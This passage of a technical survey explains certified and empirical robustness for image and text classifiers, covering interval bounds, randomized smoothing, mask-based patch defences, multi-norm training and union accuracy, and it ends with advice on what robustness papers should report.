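Jia and colleagues applied interval bounds to substitution sets. They drew the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the words allowed at a position. If φ(v)ⱼ is the j-th number in the vector of word v, the range for that number at position i is

$$\Big[\min_{v\in S(x,i)}\phi(v)_j,\ \max_{v\in S(x,i)}\phi(v)_j\Big].$$

In the earlier example, the vectors are (1, 2) for "film", (1.2, 1.5) for "movie" and (2, 2.2) for "picture". The box around them runs from 1 to 2 in the first number and from 1.5 to 2.2 in the second. It includes the corner (2, 1.5), which isn't close to any of the three words. If the next unit subtracts the second number from the first, no word gives more than −0.2, but the box allows values up to 0.5.

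To shrink this wasted space, the researchers passed ready-made word vectors through an extra layer before drawing the boxes. During training, the layer learned to arrange similar words so that a box fitted them better. When the researchers removed the layer or drew the boxes before it, none of their convolutional networks exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews.

The table compares three kinds of network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The convolutional network processes short runs of words, the LSTM processes words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, and the simplest model averages the word vectors. Each cell gives accuracy under the genetic attack, followed by certified accuracy.

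| Network | Normal training | Random substitutions added to the training data | Training on interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| Convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

The best network, a convolutional one, was 75.0% accurate under attack, compared with 7.9% for the same design trained normally. The best network's worst-case accuracy on these reviews was between 74.2% and 75.0%, a very narrow range for such large sets. The range was much wider for the convolutional network trained on random substitutions, from 0.3% to 35.2%, because interval bounds are loose for networks that weren't trained for them.

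The genetic attack sometimes needed many swaps to fool the normally trained network. Against the network trained on the bounds, it either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed altogether. On the reviews where it succeeded, that network's confidence in its original answer was usually low.

Training for the guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. But checking robustness became much faster. The proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

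The proof covers only the lists it was computed for. Dong and colleagues later reported that a convolutional network trained this way had 69.5% accuracy under PWWS, the attack that takes its synonyms from a thesaurus. Accuracy cannot fall below the certified 74.2% for the same network, reviews and lists, so at least one of these must have been different.

### Convex hulls

The convex hull, the region of all weighted averages of the word vectors, is tighter than the box. Dong and colleagues used it for adversarial training. For "film", "movie" and "picture", the hull is a triangle that fills about 39% of the box. Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and the box extends in all of them around a flat triangle, so the triangle fills a far smaller share of it.

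A weighted sum over a hull reaches its highest value at a corner, and here the corners are words. A program can therefore bound the first layer exactly by trying each word. The later layers are harder to bound because the hull changes shape as it passes through the network. Dong and colleagues proved nothing about the hull, so their 79.0% on IMDB is only accuracy under attack.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used a hull to deal with a cap on the number of swaps. A box around every position includes texts in which all the words have changed, even if the attacker may change only three. Their method treats the whole text as one long vector x. It makes each single swap separately, which gives vectors p₁, p₂ and so on, and then multiplies each change by the cap k:

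$$z_m=x+k\,(p_m-x).$$

The convex hull of x and all the zₘ contains every text with up to k swaps. For example, making two swaps together gives the same point as doubling each swap and averaging the results. The method uses ordinary interval bounds after the first layer.

The scaled hull can give a looser or tighter bound than the box. In the film review with a cap of two, the scaled hull allows the swap from "best" to "better" to be doubled, which lowers the score by 1.6, to −0.5, so the proof fails. The true worst score is 0.1, and the box, which allows all three swaps, gives a closer bound of −0.1. In a text of 100 words where each swap lowers the score by 0.1 and the cap is three, the box allows a fall of 10, while the scaled hull gives the exact answer of 0.3. Both bounds are valid, so a tester can compute both and keep the tighter one.

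If a set is very small, a computer can check every input in it instead of computing bounds. Huang and colleagues give the example of a seven-word sentence with up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard, which has 2,951 variants.

An L∞ ball around an image is already convex, so a convex hull helps only in later layers. Suppose a ReLU unit's input lies between −1 and 1. The graph of its output is flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to 1, and the convex hull of this graph is a triangle. Some proof methods use these triangles and also track which units share inputs. In the example with two copies of a pixel, they would show that the output is always 0.1. These methods need more computation than interval bounds, and they can still fail because the triangle includes input-output pairs that the unit never produces.

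Huang and colleagues call these methods incomplete because they may fail to prove something true. Complete methods find the exact worst case but are hard to run on large networks. Tjeng and colleagues built a complete solver for handwritten digits, and it ran out of time on some images even for a small network.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the input can only slightly change how often each label comes up, so a label with a large enough lead stays the most common. The method doesn't need to track bounds through the network.

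Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the correct label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The result that Zhao and colleagues state guarantees the label for every change with an L2 size of at most

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the linear classifier with six pixels and noise of σ = 0.2, the score is positive in about 90% of noisy copies. The formula then gives R = 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.256, exactly the L2 budget at which the score reaches zero. Smoothing finds this radius from the shares of the two labels, without using the classifier's weights.

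That makes the method suitable for networks of any depth, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and each answer requires running the network many times. The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only at a stated level of confidence. If the vote is too close, the procedure returns no answer. More noise allows a larger radius but also makes the input harder to recognize.

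For norm balls, randomized smoothing works best in L2. To guarantee the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the network has to classify about 84% of noisy copies correctly if there is only one rival label. The L∞ budget of 8/255 is much more demanding, because the smallest L2 ball that contains the L∞ ball has a radius of 1.74. With the same noise, the network could be wrong on only about one noisy copy in 4,000. For a 224 × 224 colour image at 4/255, the radius is about 6.1. Even with σ = 1, the network would have to be wrong on fewer than one copy in a billion, an error rate too low to confirm by sampling.

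Zhao and colleagues combined smoothing with interval bounds to handle word substitutions, which don't form a norm ball. A shallow network, the encoder, first turns the text into a vector. Interval bounds on the encoder limit how far any permitted rewording can move this vector. The rest of the network, which can be deep, receives the vector with Gaussian noise added. If the vector can't move further than R, no rewording in the set can change the label. Interval bounds are fairly tight for a shallow encoder, and smoothing handles the deeper layers.

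This method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 69.3% for the next-best method in the same study. The second figure is lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had reported three years earlier, so these percentages alone aren't enough to rank results from different papers.

### Two masks against one patch

A simpler defence against patches is to cover the patch. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, an earlier defence based on interval bounds certified only 30.8% of images, and its training took too much compute for ImageNet. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead covered parts of the image with blank masks and compared the labels that an ordinary classifier gave.

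The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks must be placed so that at least one of them hides it completely, wherever it is. In one dimension, if the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the previous one, the masks have to be at least

$$m=p+s-1$$

pixels wide. For six pixels and a patch two pixels wide, three masks are enough: one over pixels 1–3, one over 3–5 and one over 4–6. Wider steps need fewer but larger masks, which hide more of the picture. For images, Xiang and colleagues usually used a 6 × 6 grid of 36 overlapping masks.

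When an image arrives, the defence follows these steps:

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the label. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different one, leave it in place and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all these two-mask images get the same label as the first mask alone, return that label.
3. If no label passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

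In the paper's illustration, a photo of a dog has a patch on it. Most masks leave at least part of the patch visible, and the classifier outputs "cat". One mask gives "fox", and another, which hides the patch, gives "dog". The "fox" label changes when second masks are added, so the defence discards it. The "dog" label stays the same under every second mask, so the defence returns "dog".

The proof depends on a test of the original image, before anyone adds a patch. The tester applies every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, and checks that the classifier always gives the correct label. Suppose an image passes, and an attacker then adds any patch of the permitted size. At least one mask, M, hides the patch completely, so the patched image with M applied is identical to the original with M applied. The defence then can't return a wrong label at any step:

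- **All masks agree in step 1.** M gives the correct label, so the label they agree on is correct.
- **A less common label passes step 2.** Suppose a mask N gives a wrong label. One of the second masks added to N is M, which hides the patch. The image is now the original with N and M applied, and the classifier gets it right. The labels disagree, so the defence discards the wrong one.
- **The defence reaches step 3.** If the most common label were wrong, M's correct label would be one of the less common ones. It would have passed step 2, because every image with M applied is free of the patch. The defence would already have returned it.

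The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it, so it covers attackers who know everything about the defence. It does require the correct label and the unpatched image, so it applies to images in a test set but not to individual images the system receives later. Passing the test guarantees that an image is safe, but an image that fails might still be safe.

With a Vision Transformer, the defence classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, against 84.8% for the undefended model. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, while the best earlier defence in the comparison certified 26.0%. Using 36 masks took about 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

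### Traffic signs

The two-mask test works only if the classifier can recognize an object with parts of it covered. Saxena and colleagues found that it failed almost completely on German traffic signs. They tested 2,000 images with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. On 32 × 32 images, this patch is 5 × 5 and each mask is 9 × 9, large enough to hide the digits of a speed limit. An image passes only if the classifier is right for all 666 pairs of masks, so a few masks over the centre are enough to fail it. With the small network, none of the 651 speed limit signs passed.

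To solve this, they trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks. Half the time, they chose one of the two masks from the central part of the grid. The defence did not change, so the proof still applies.

| Classifier | Training | Certified | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Normal | 1.7% | 93.8% | 72.8% |
| Small network | With mask pairs | 53.5% | 93.2% | 80.9% |
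| ResNet-50 | Normal | 4.8% | 96.1% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | With mask pairs | 60.0% | 93.7% | 85.7% |

All the figures are for classifiers with the masking defence. With normal training, the defence certified very little, and accuracy under attack was slightly lower than with no defence because the masks caused mistakes. The accuracies under attack are again loose upper bounds, partly because the attack targeted the undefended classifier. For the better-trained ResNet-50, a larger network, worst-case accuracy is between 60.0% and 85.7%. Saxena and colleagues trained each model only once.

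Xiang and colleagues had already trained with masks by fine-tuning their models on images with random squares removed, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improved the choice of squares for ordinary photographs. The effect is much larger for traffic signs because so much of their information is in a small area.

Saxena and colleagues say that covering the centre forces the classifier to rely on cues nearer the edge. But a speed limit sign with both digits hidden has no legitimate cues to the limit, so a classifier that still answers correctly must be using something else in the picture, perhaps a shortcut of the kind Tramèr and colleagues found in handwritten digits. Certified accuracy for each type of sign, and a test on signs photographed in new places, would help to show what the classifier has learned.

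### CertMask and MRCert

CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, uses only one round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them (usually 6) hide any patch of the known size. If the model's labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

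This figure needs caution because the paper proves that k masks hide the patch, but not that the vote then returns the correct label. Its four theorems are about where to place the masks and how many are necessary. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the correct label, and the attacker designs the patch so that a seventh mask does too. The correct label then appears seven times, but if all the other masks give the attacker's label, CertMask returns that label because it is the most common. A proof would have to rule this out for every patch, which is the purpose of PatchCleanser's second round of masks.

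The claim of greater speed also depends on the number of masks. For a patch 32 pixels wide and masks 48 pixels wide, CertMask's formula gives 1,176 masked images. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666, even if it tries every pair.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation. A deployed system receives an image that may already have a patch on it, and it doesn't have the original to test. If the patch has fooled the classifier, PatchCleanser can recover the right label but can't certify it. Because the correct label is unknown, the two-mask test would have to use the classifier's label for the unmasked image instead. The mask that hides the patch would restore the original label, which disagrees with that one, so the test would fail.

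MRCert tries to find a label that no further patch could change. The original image differs from the received one only where the patch is, so restoring it is itself a patch-sized change. If no such change can alter the label, the original must have the same label. To prove this for an image that has fooled the classifier, MRCert needs a first mask whose label stays the same under every combination of three more masks. The certificate assumes that the received image has at most one patch of a given size, and it doesn't guarantee a correct label if the classifier would have misclassified the original.

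MRCert's stronger guarantee covers fewer images because four masks hide more of an image than two do. On unaltered ImageNet images, MRCert certified 57.8% against a patch 16 pixels wide and 39.5% against one 32 pixels wide. *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster successor to PatchCleanser that can also apply the masks to a network's intermediate features, certified 63.5% and 53.4%. Zhou and colleagues then attacked 500 images. Among those whose 16-pixel patch fooled the unprotected classifier, MRCert gave a correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none.

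### The assumed size of the patch

All these certificates depend on a patch size that the defender chooses in advance.

| Defence | Images | Assumed patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | One square of up to 2% of the pixels | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Saxena and colleagues' training | Traffic signs | One square of up to 2.4% | 60.0% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | One rectangle of known size, here 2% | 75.5% claimed |
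| MRCert | ImageNet | One square 32 pixels wide, about 2% | 39.5% |

Jacob and colleagues, who extended the two-mask method to images with several labels, treat the patch size as a security parameter because larger patches need larger masks. Overestimating the size lowers certified accuracy somewhat. When Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the patch's real area, their defence still certified more images than any earlier defence. Certified accuracy fell to 20.5% for a patch 112 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, which covers a quarter of the picture.

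Assuming too small a patch size is worse, because the proof no longer applies. In the traffic sign experiment, the first mask in a row covers pixels 1–9 and the second covers pixels 6–14. Every patch five pixels wide that starts in the first mask fits inside one of the two. A patch six pixels wide, placed over pixels 5–10, fits inside neither, so the 60.0% guarantee does not cover an attacker whose patch is one pixel wider than assumed.

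Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. A strip one pixel high and 224 pixels long covers less than 1% of an ImageNet picture but doesn't fit under a mask made for a small square. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture. On 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares alone. It was 45.8% for two square patches of 1% each and 63.2% for a single square of 2%. The total area was the same, but with two patches the defence had to use masks in pairs to hide both, and the test had to check combinations of four masks.

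## Testing the model outside the set it was built for

A model's score on a constraint set depends only on its answers inside that set. Changing its answers to every input outside the sets around the test images would leave its robust accuracy and certified accuracy unchanged. A good score on one set therefore does not guarantee a good score on another unless the second lies inside the first.

In practice, some protection carries over, partly because the sets overlap. For CIFAR-10, the L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains every change of up to about 2.3/255 per pixel value. A proof of robustness for that ball therefore also covers the L∞ ball of about that radius, but not the usual one of 8/255.

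Robustness on two sets can also protect inputs between them. If a linear classifier is right throughout both sets, it is also right on any weighted average of an input from each. In *RAMP*, a method for training against several norms at once, Jiang and Singh (2024) note that the smallest of their three balls consists mostly of such averages of inputs from the other two. Neural networks aren't linear, so this makes transfer to the smallest ball plausible but doesn't prove it.

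Some images may also be easy to classify whatever the attacker does to them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) suggest this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* because their models tended to withstand either every type of attack on an image or none.

### Accuracy on a union of sets

An attacker who can choose between several constraint sets has their union:

$$S_\cup(x)=S_1(x)\cup S_2(x)\cup\dots\cup S_n(x).$$

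Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in every set. A tester estimates it by running an attack in each set and counting an input only if every attack fails.

Suppose seven of ten images survive an attack in one set, six survive an attack in another, and four survive both. The average accuracy is 65% and the lower of the two scores is 60%, but union accuracy is 40%, because an attacker who picks the better attack for each image succeeds on the other six.

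The separate scores don't determine the union. If the shares that survive are a and b, the union accuracy u satisfies

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\ \le\ u\ \le\ \min(a,b).$$

If a classifier scores 70% against one kind of perturbation and 60% against another on the same images, the share it classifies correctly under both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. To calculate that share, the tester has to keep the result for each image.

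Not all papers define union accuracy the same way. *S2O* (2026) follows the usual definition and points out that union accuracy can't exceed the lowest score for a single norm. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "Union" for the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy, which would give the ten images a score of 65%.

### Experiments from 2019

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained each network against one type of attack up to a maximum size, then tested it against 32 attacks of five types, with six or seven sizes of each type. Three types were L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. The fourth limited changes to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to represent an image. The fifth was an elastic attack that moved pixels around smoothly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and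 stretched.

Robustness to elastic attacks transferred poorly. Training against large elastic changes generally improved accuracy on them but lowered it on all other types. Training against L2 attacks worked better. Compared with L∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else.

The range of sizes affected these comparisons. When Kang and colleagues deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. They recommend testing several types of change at several sizes. The smallest size should have little effect on training, and the largest should greatly reduce accuracy or confuse people.

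Perturbations at that upper limit may not preserve an image's true label. The largest L2 budget was 4,800 on the 0–255 scale, or about 18.8 on the 0–1 scale. That is close to the 19 that Tramèr and colleagues needed to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, so some outputs counted as errors at the top of the range may be correct.

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one model could withstand several types of attack. They first proved that this is impossible for a simple artificial task. Each input has one strong number, which is +1 or −1, and many weak numbers that lean slightly towards the correct label. For example, the strong number might always match the label, while 10,000 weak numbers might average 0.03 for positive inputs and −0.03 for negative ones.

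An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift all the weak numbers of a positive input so that they average −0.03, but can't reverse the strong number. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong number of a negative input from −1 to +1, but hardly affects the average of the weak ones. The L∞ attacker leaves the strong number alone, so the two attacks produce matching inputs, with a strong number of +1 and weak numbers that average −0.03. Nothing in these inputs indicates which label is correct, so a classifier's average accuracy against the two attacks can't exceed 50%. A model that uses only the strong number resists the L∞ attack, and one that uses only the weak numbers resists the L1 attack almost every time.

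Real images may not have this structure, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To train a model against several attacks, they either averaged the losses from all the attacks or used only the highest loss for each image. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits.

| Trained against | L∞, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
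| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average loss | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, highest loss | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Robustness transferred fairly well between L1 and L2 but hardly at all between L∞ and the other two. Training on all three raised union accuracy to about 52%. A single model that matched the best specialist in every column could have reached 71.8% if its errors fell on the same digits.

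The last model had looked robust to L1 and L2 attacks when the researchers used gradients to search for errors. Its accuracy fell to 52% when they added attacks that use only the model's predicted label. The cause was the first layer, which had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which is still below the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise it past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below that point, so it doesn't lead a gradient search to raise the pixel. Adversarial training with a strong gradient attack had therefore led the model to mask its gradients.

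The CIFAR-10 results were better. With budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1, a model trained only on L∞ attacks scored 71.0% against L∞ attacks and 16.4% against L1 attacks. Training on the worse attack for each image gave 65.7% against L∞, 62.5% against L1 and 61.1% when the attacker could use either. If the two attacks had succeeded independently, that last figure would have been about 41%. Because 61.1% is close to the maximum possible, 62.5%, Tramèr and Boneh think that some images are easy to classify correctly under any attack.

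A union of threat models still leaves out attackers who combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split the budget between two methods, for example by rotating an image through up to half the permitted angle and adding L∞ noise at half strength. Models trained on both rotations and noise had 83.8% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker had to choose one method, and 62.6% when the attacker could combine them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise made less difference, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

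### Multi-norm results since 2024

*Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ section of RobustBench under other norms as well. Compared with their L∞ scores, the models lost 12.3 percentage points on average across the norms and 23.5 points under their worst norm. L1 was the worst norm for all four models whose detailed results the paper shows.

The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section puts that gap at 11.2 points and gives 23.5 as the drop from L∞ to the worst norm. Union accuracy could be even lower than the worst norm's score. The size of the drop also depends on the attacks and their budgets. Tramèr and Boneh's L∞ model lost almost 55 points when they switched to L1 attacks.

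Other researchers have tried to raise union accuracy through training. Jiang and Singh started with models robust to L∞ attacks and trained them further on both L∞ and L1 attacks. Their method also trains the model to produce similar outputs for the two altered versions of an image. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead uses a network with several parts, called experts, and a router that assigns each image to an expert. Some experts specialize in particular norms and others in unaltered images.

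| Method and data | Budgets for L1 / L2 / L∞ | Unaltered | Lowest single norm | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Singh, CIFAR-10 | 12 / 0.5 / 8/255 | 90.6% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Jiang and Singh, ImageNet | 255 / 2 / 4/255 | 66.0% | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-100 | 12 / 0.5 / 8/255 | 58.34% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
| Zhang and Wang, 100 ImageNet classes | 75 / 2 / 4/255 | 73.58% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

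In every row, union accuracy is within about 2.5 points of the lowest single score, so most images that survive the hardest attack also survive the others. The two ImageNet rows are not comparable because one has ten times as many classes and an L1 budget more than three times as large.

Budgets can also change which method looks better. Jiang and Singh compared their method with E-AT, which trains on L1 and L∞ attacks but not L2. With an L2 budget of 0.5, a small network trained with E-AT scored 67.5% on L2 attacks, and a similar method that did train on them scored 68.0%. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget to 1.5, the L2 ball became too large for training on L1 and L∞ attacks to cover it, and E-AT's L2 accuracy and union accuracy were both only 25.5%. Training on the worst of all three attacks gave a union accuracy of 35.6%, and their own method gave 37.1%.

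*S2O* extends Jiang and Singh's training with a term that depends on statistics of the network's weights. The paper reports the best union accuracy so far both at this setting with the larger L2 budget and at another with an L∞ budget of only 2/255. Neither is the standard combination of budgets.

Zhang and Wang also tested an attack designed for their own architecture. It stayed inside the L∞ ball but pushed the router towards the expert for L1 attacks, which is weaker against L∞ perturbations. Accuracy fell to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on the ImageNet classes, below the union accuracies in the table, which come from AutoAttack. The union includes the L∞ ball, so if both tests used the same images, the reported union accuracies are too high.

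The same experiment gives a reason to distrust small improvements under a standard attack. When the researchers allowed more specialized experts on the ImageNet classes, L∞ accuracy rose from 41.96% to 47.53% under AutoAttack but fell from 38.18% to 15.67% under the attack on the router.

### From one family of sets to another

The three norms all measure changes to pixel values. Patches and reworded texts are further from what norm-based training covers, and the evidence about transfer to them is more limited.

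The line that Gilmer and colleagues drew across handwritten digits fooled a model that scored well inside its norm ball. Like a square patch, the line makes a large change in a small part of the image. Results for scattered pixels on CIFAR-10 are less extreme. In Jiang and Singh's tests, a model trained on L∞ attacks was 55.5% accurate against an L0 attack, while one trained on L1 attacks was 79.0% accurate. Training on norm-bounded attacks can therefore give some protection against large local changes, and the choice of norm affects how much. But an L0 attack may scatter the pixels it changes, so these figures don't replace a test with patches.

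Enlarging the norm ball until it contains patches isn't practical. A black sticker on a white sign changes pixels by nearly the full 255 on the 0–255 scale. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), which tests norm-based defences against eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers, trained models with L∞ budgets of 4 and 8 on that scale. Training made no progress at 16. The researchers also tried starting at 4 and doubling the budget in stages.

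Conversely, a proof against patches doesn't cover faint noise over the whole image. PatchCleanser's proof depends on a mask that hides everything the attacker changed, and no such mask exists if she changes every pixel slightly. She could optimize the noise to produce the same wrong label under all the masks, and the defence would then return that label because the masked predictions agree. Whether she can do this while keeping each pixel's change within 8/255 depends on the classifier behind the masks. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy doesn't measure this, so the tester needs to run a separate norm-ball attack on the complete defence.

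Certified accuracy for synonyms likewise leaves typos and paraphrases untested. Jia and colleagues removed words that were missing from their vocabulary. If a deployed filter did the same, it would shorten "the soup was awfu1" to "the soup was", losing the most important word. The proof covers neither that deletion nor a paraphrase such as "I have had better soup from a tin". A model might still handle both texts correctly, but someone would have to test it on such inputs to find out.

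### Training on unions

Including more sets in training helps to some extent, as the multi-norm results show, but each added set requires more computation. A search that takes ten steps in one ball takes thirty in three, for every image on every pass through the training data. Tramèr and Boneh say that avoiding this increase would require an efficient search of the union itself, which may be hard when the sets barely overlap.

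Choosing one attack at random for each training step takes about as much computation as training on a single set, but gives lower union accuracy than using the worst of the attacks. On a small CIFAR-10 network with the usual budgets, union accuracy was 40.4% with random choice among three norms, 42.4% with random choice between L1 and L∞, 44.0% with the worst of the three attacks, and 44.6% with Jiang and Singh's method. Random choice among three norms was the most accurate on unaltered images, at 83.9%, compared with 80.4% for the worst of the three attacks and 81.2% for Jiang and Singh's method. Zhang and Wang reduced the computation in one stage of their training by about 36% by updating only the 30% of parameters that seemed most important.

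A more basic objection is that the defender has to list the sets in advance. An attack that combines two of them or uses an unlisted method still falls outside the union. For example, a spammer could misspell a word for which the filter's developers had considered only synonyms.

### Perceptual distances

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed a different approach in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Instead of listing many kinds of change, the defender uses one set based on a learned measure of how similar two images look. A neural network converts each image x into a list of internal values, φ(x), and the set contains images whose lists are close:

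$$S(x)=\{x':\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The hope is that images altered by a slight stretch, a change of colour or faint noise will all be close by this measure, even though their pixel values are far apart. Training on the set could then protect against attacks that nobody had listed.

Searching such a set takes more computation than searching a norm ball. The attacker has to run the network that measures distance as well as the classifier, and she can't bring an image back into the set by clipping each pixel.

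The network's distance can also be wrong. It may be small between images that look different to people, and a search for the worst case would tend to find exactly those images. Tramèr and colleagues' proof applies here too, so a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Shirian and colleagues used two learned distances, LPIPS and DISTS, to compare their capped L1 attacks with ordinary ones. Some of the capped attacks scored as closer to the original, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show that people would miss the changes. People need to check the labels in a perceptual set, as they do in any other.

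### Attacks withheld from training

Developers can also keep some attacks out of training and use them only for the final test. Jiang and Singh did this with six attacks from Laidlaw and colleagues: an L0 attack, an elastic attack, a JPEG attack and three that add patterns resembling fog, snow or striped texture. They also measured accuracy on common corruptions, which are ordinary image damage that no attacker has optimized. All the models in the table are for CIFAR-10 and have the same architecture.

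| Training | Common corruptions | Average of six attacks | Union of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks | 78.2% | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| L2 attacks | 77.2% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| L∞ attacks | 73.4% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| E-AT (L1 and L∞) | 71.5% | 49.4% | 21.9% |
| Worst of three norms | 71.0% | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| Jiang and Singh's method | 75.5% | 50.9% | 26.1% |
| Method for common corruptions | 91.1% | 42.7% | 0.0% |

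Training on several norms improved union accuracy on unseen attacks, which is good evidence of transfer. But even the best model failed on almost three quarters of the images. The gains were also uneven. Compared with L∞ training, Jiang and Singh's method raised accuracy on the JPEG attack from 33.4% to 56.1% but lowered it on fog from 44.7% to 40.5%.

Average accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. The L1 model has a slightly higher average than the L∞ model but a much lower union accuracy. The last row shows that robustness to random damage does not imply robustness to attacks. That model was by far the best on common corruptions, yet for every image, at least one of the six attacks succeeded.

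Each withheld attack adds computation to testing but not to training. Choosing attacks that differ enough from the training attacks to be informative is harder. A model trained on L∞ noise at 8/255 will probably do well against L∞ noise at 6/255, so reporting the second as a withheld test would be misleading. The description of the attacker can suggest which attacks to withhold. For the pirated boxing match, a tester might withhold cropping and wide borders, since real pirates use them. The attacks must also preserve the correct label, which fog fails to do if it is thick enough to hide the object completely.

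A published collection of attacks also doesn't stay held out for long. Once it becomes a standard test, developers can choose the training method that does best on it, even if they never train on the attacks themselves.

### What to report

A reader should be able to reconstruct the test from the paper and see where its results stop applying. That requires at least the following:

- **The exact sets.** For a norm ball, give the norm, budget, pixel scale and image size, along with any additional limit. An L1 budget alone doesn't tell readers whether an attack used a few bright dots or a faint pattern. For patches, give the size, shape, number and permitted positions. For text, publish the word lists and say whether they stay fixed during the attack and how many words may change.
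- **The attack or proof.** Name each attack, the number of steps and restarts, and what the attacker knew about the model. Say whether anyone designed an attack for this particular defence, since the standard ones missed many of the errors in Zhang and Wang's model. For a proof, state its assumptions, such as the largest patch it covers.
- **Accuracy on each set and on their union.** Give accuracy on unaltered inputs as well. Calculate the union image by image, and publish the individual results so that others can add another attack later. Keep figures from attacks separate from figures from proofs.
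- **Results on at least one withheld set.** Explain why the attacker might use it, how it differs from the sets used in training, and how people checked that the labels survived. Say when the developers first saw the results. If they changed the model afterwards, that set is no longer withheld, and the new version needs a test on a different one.
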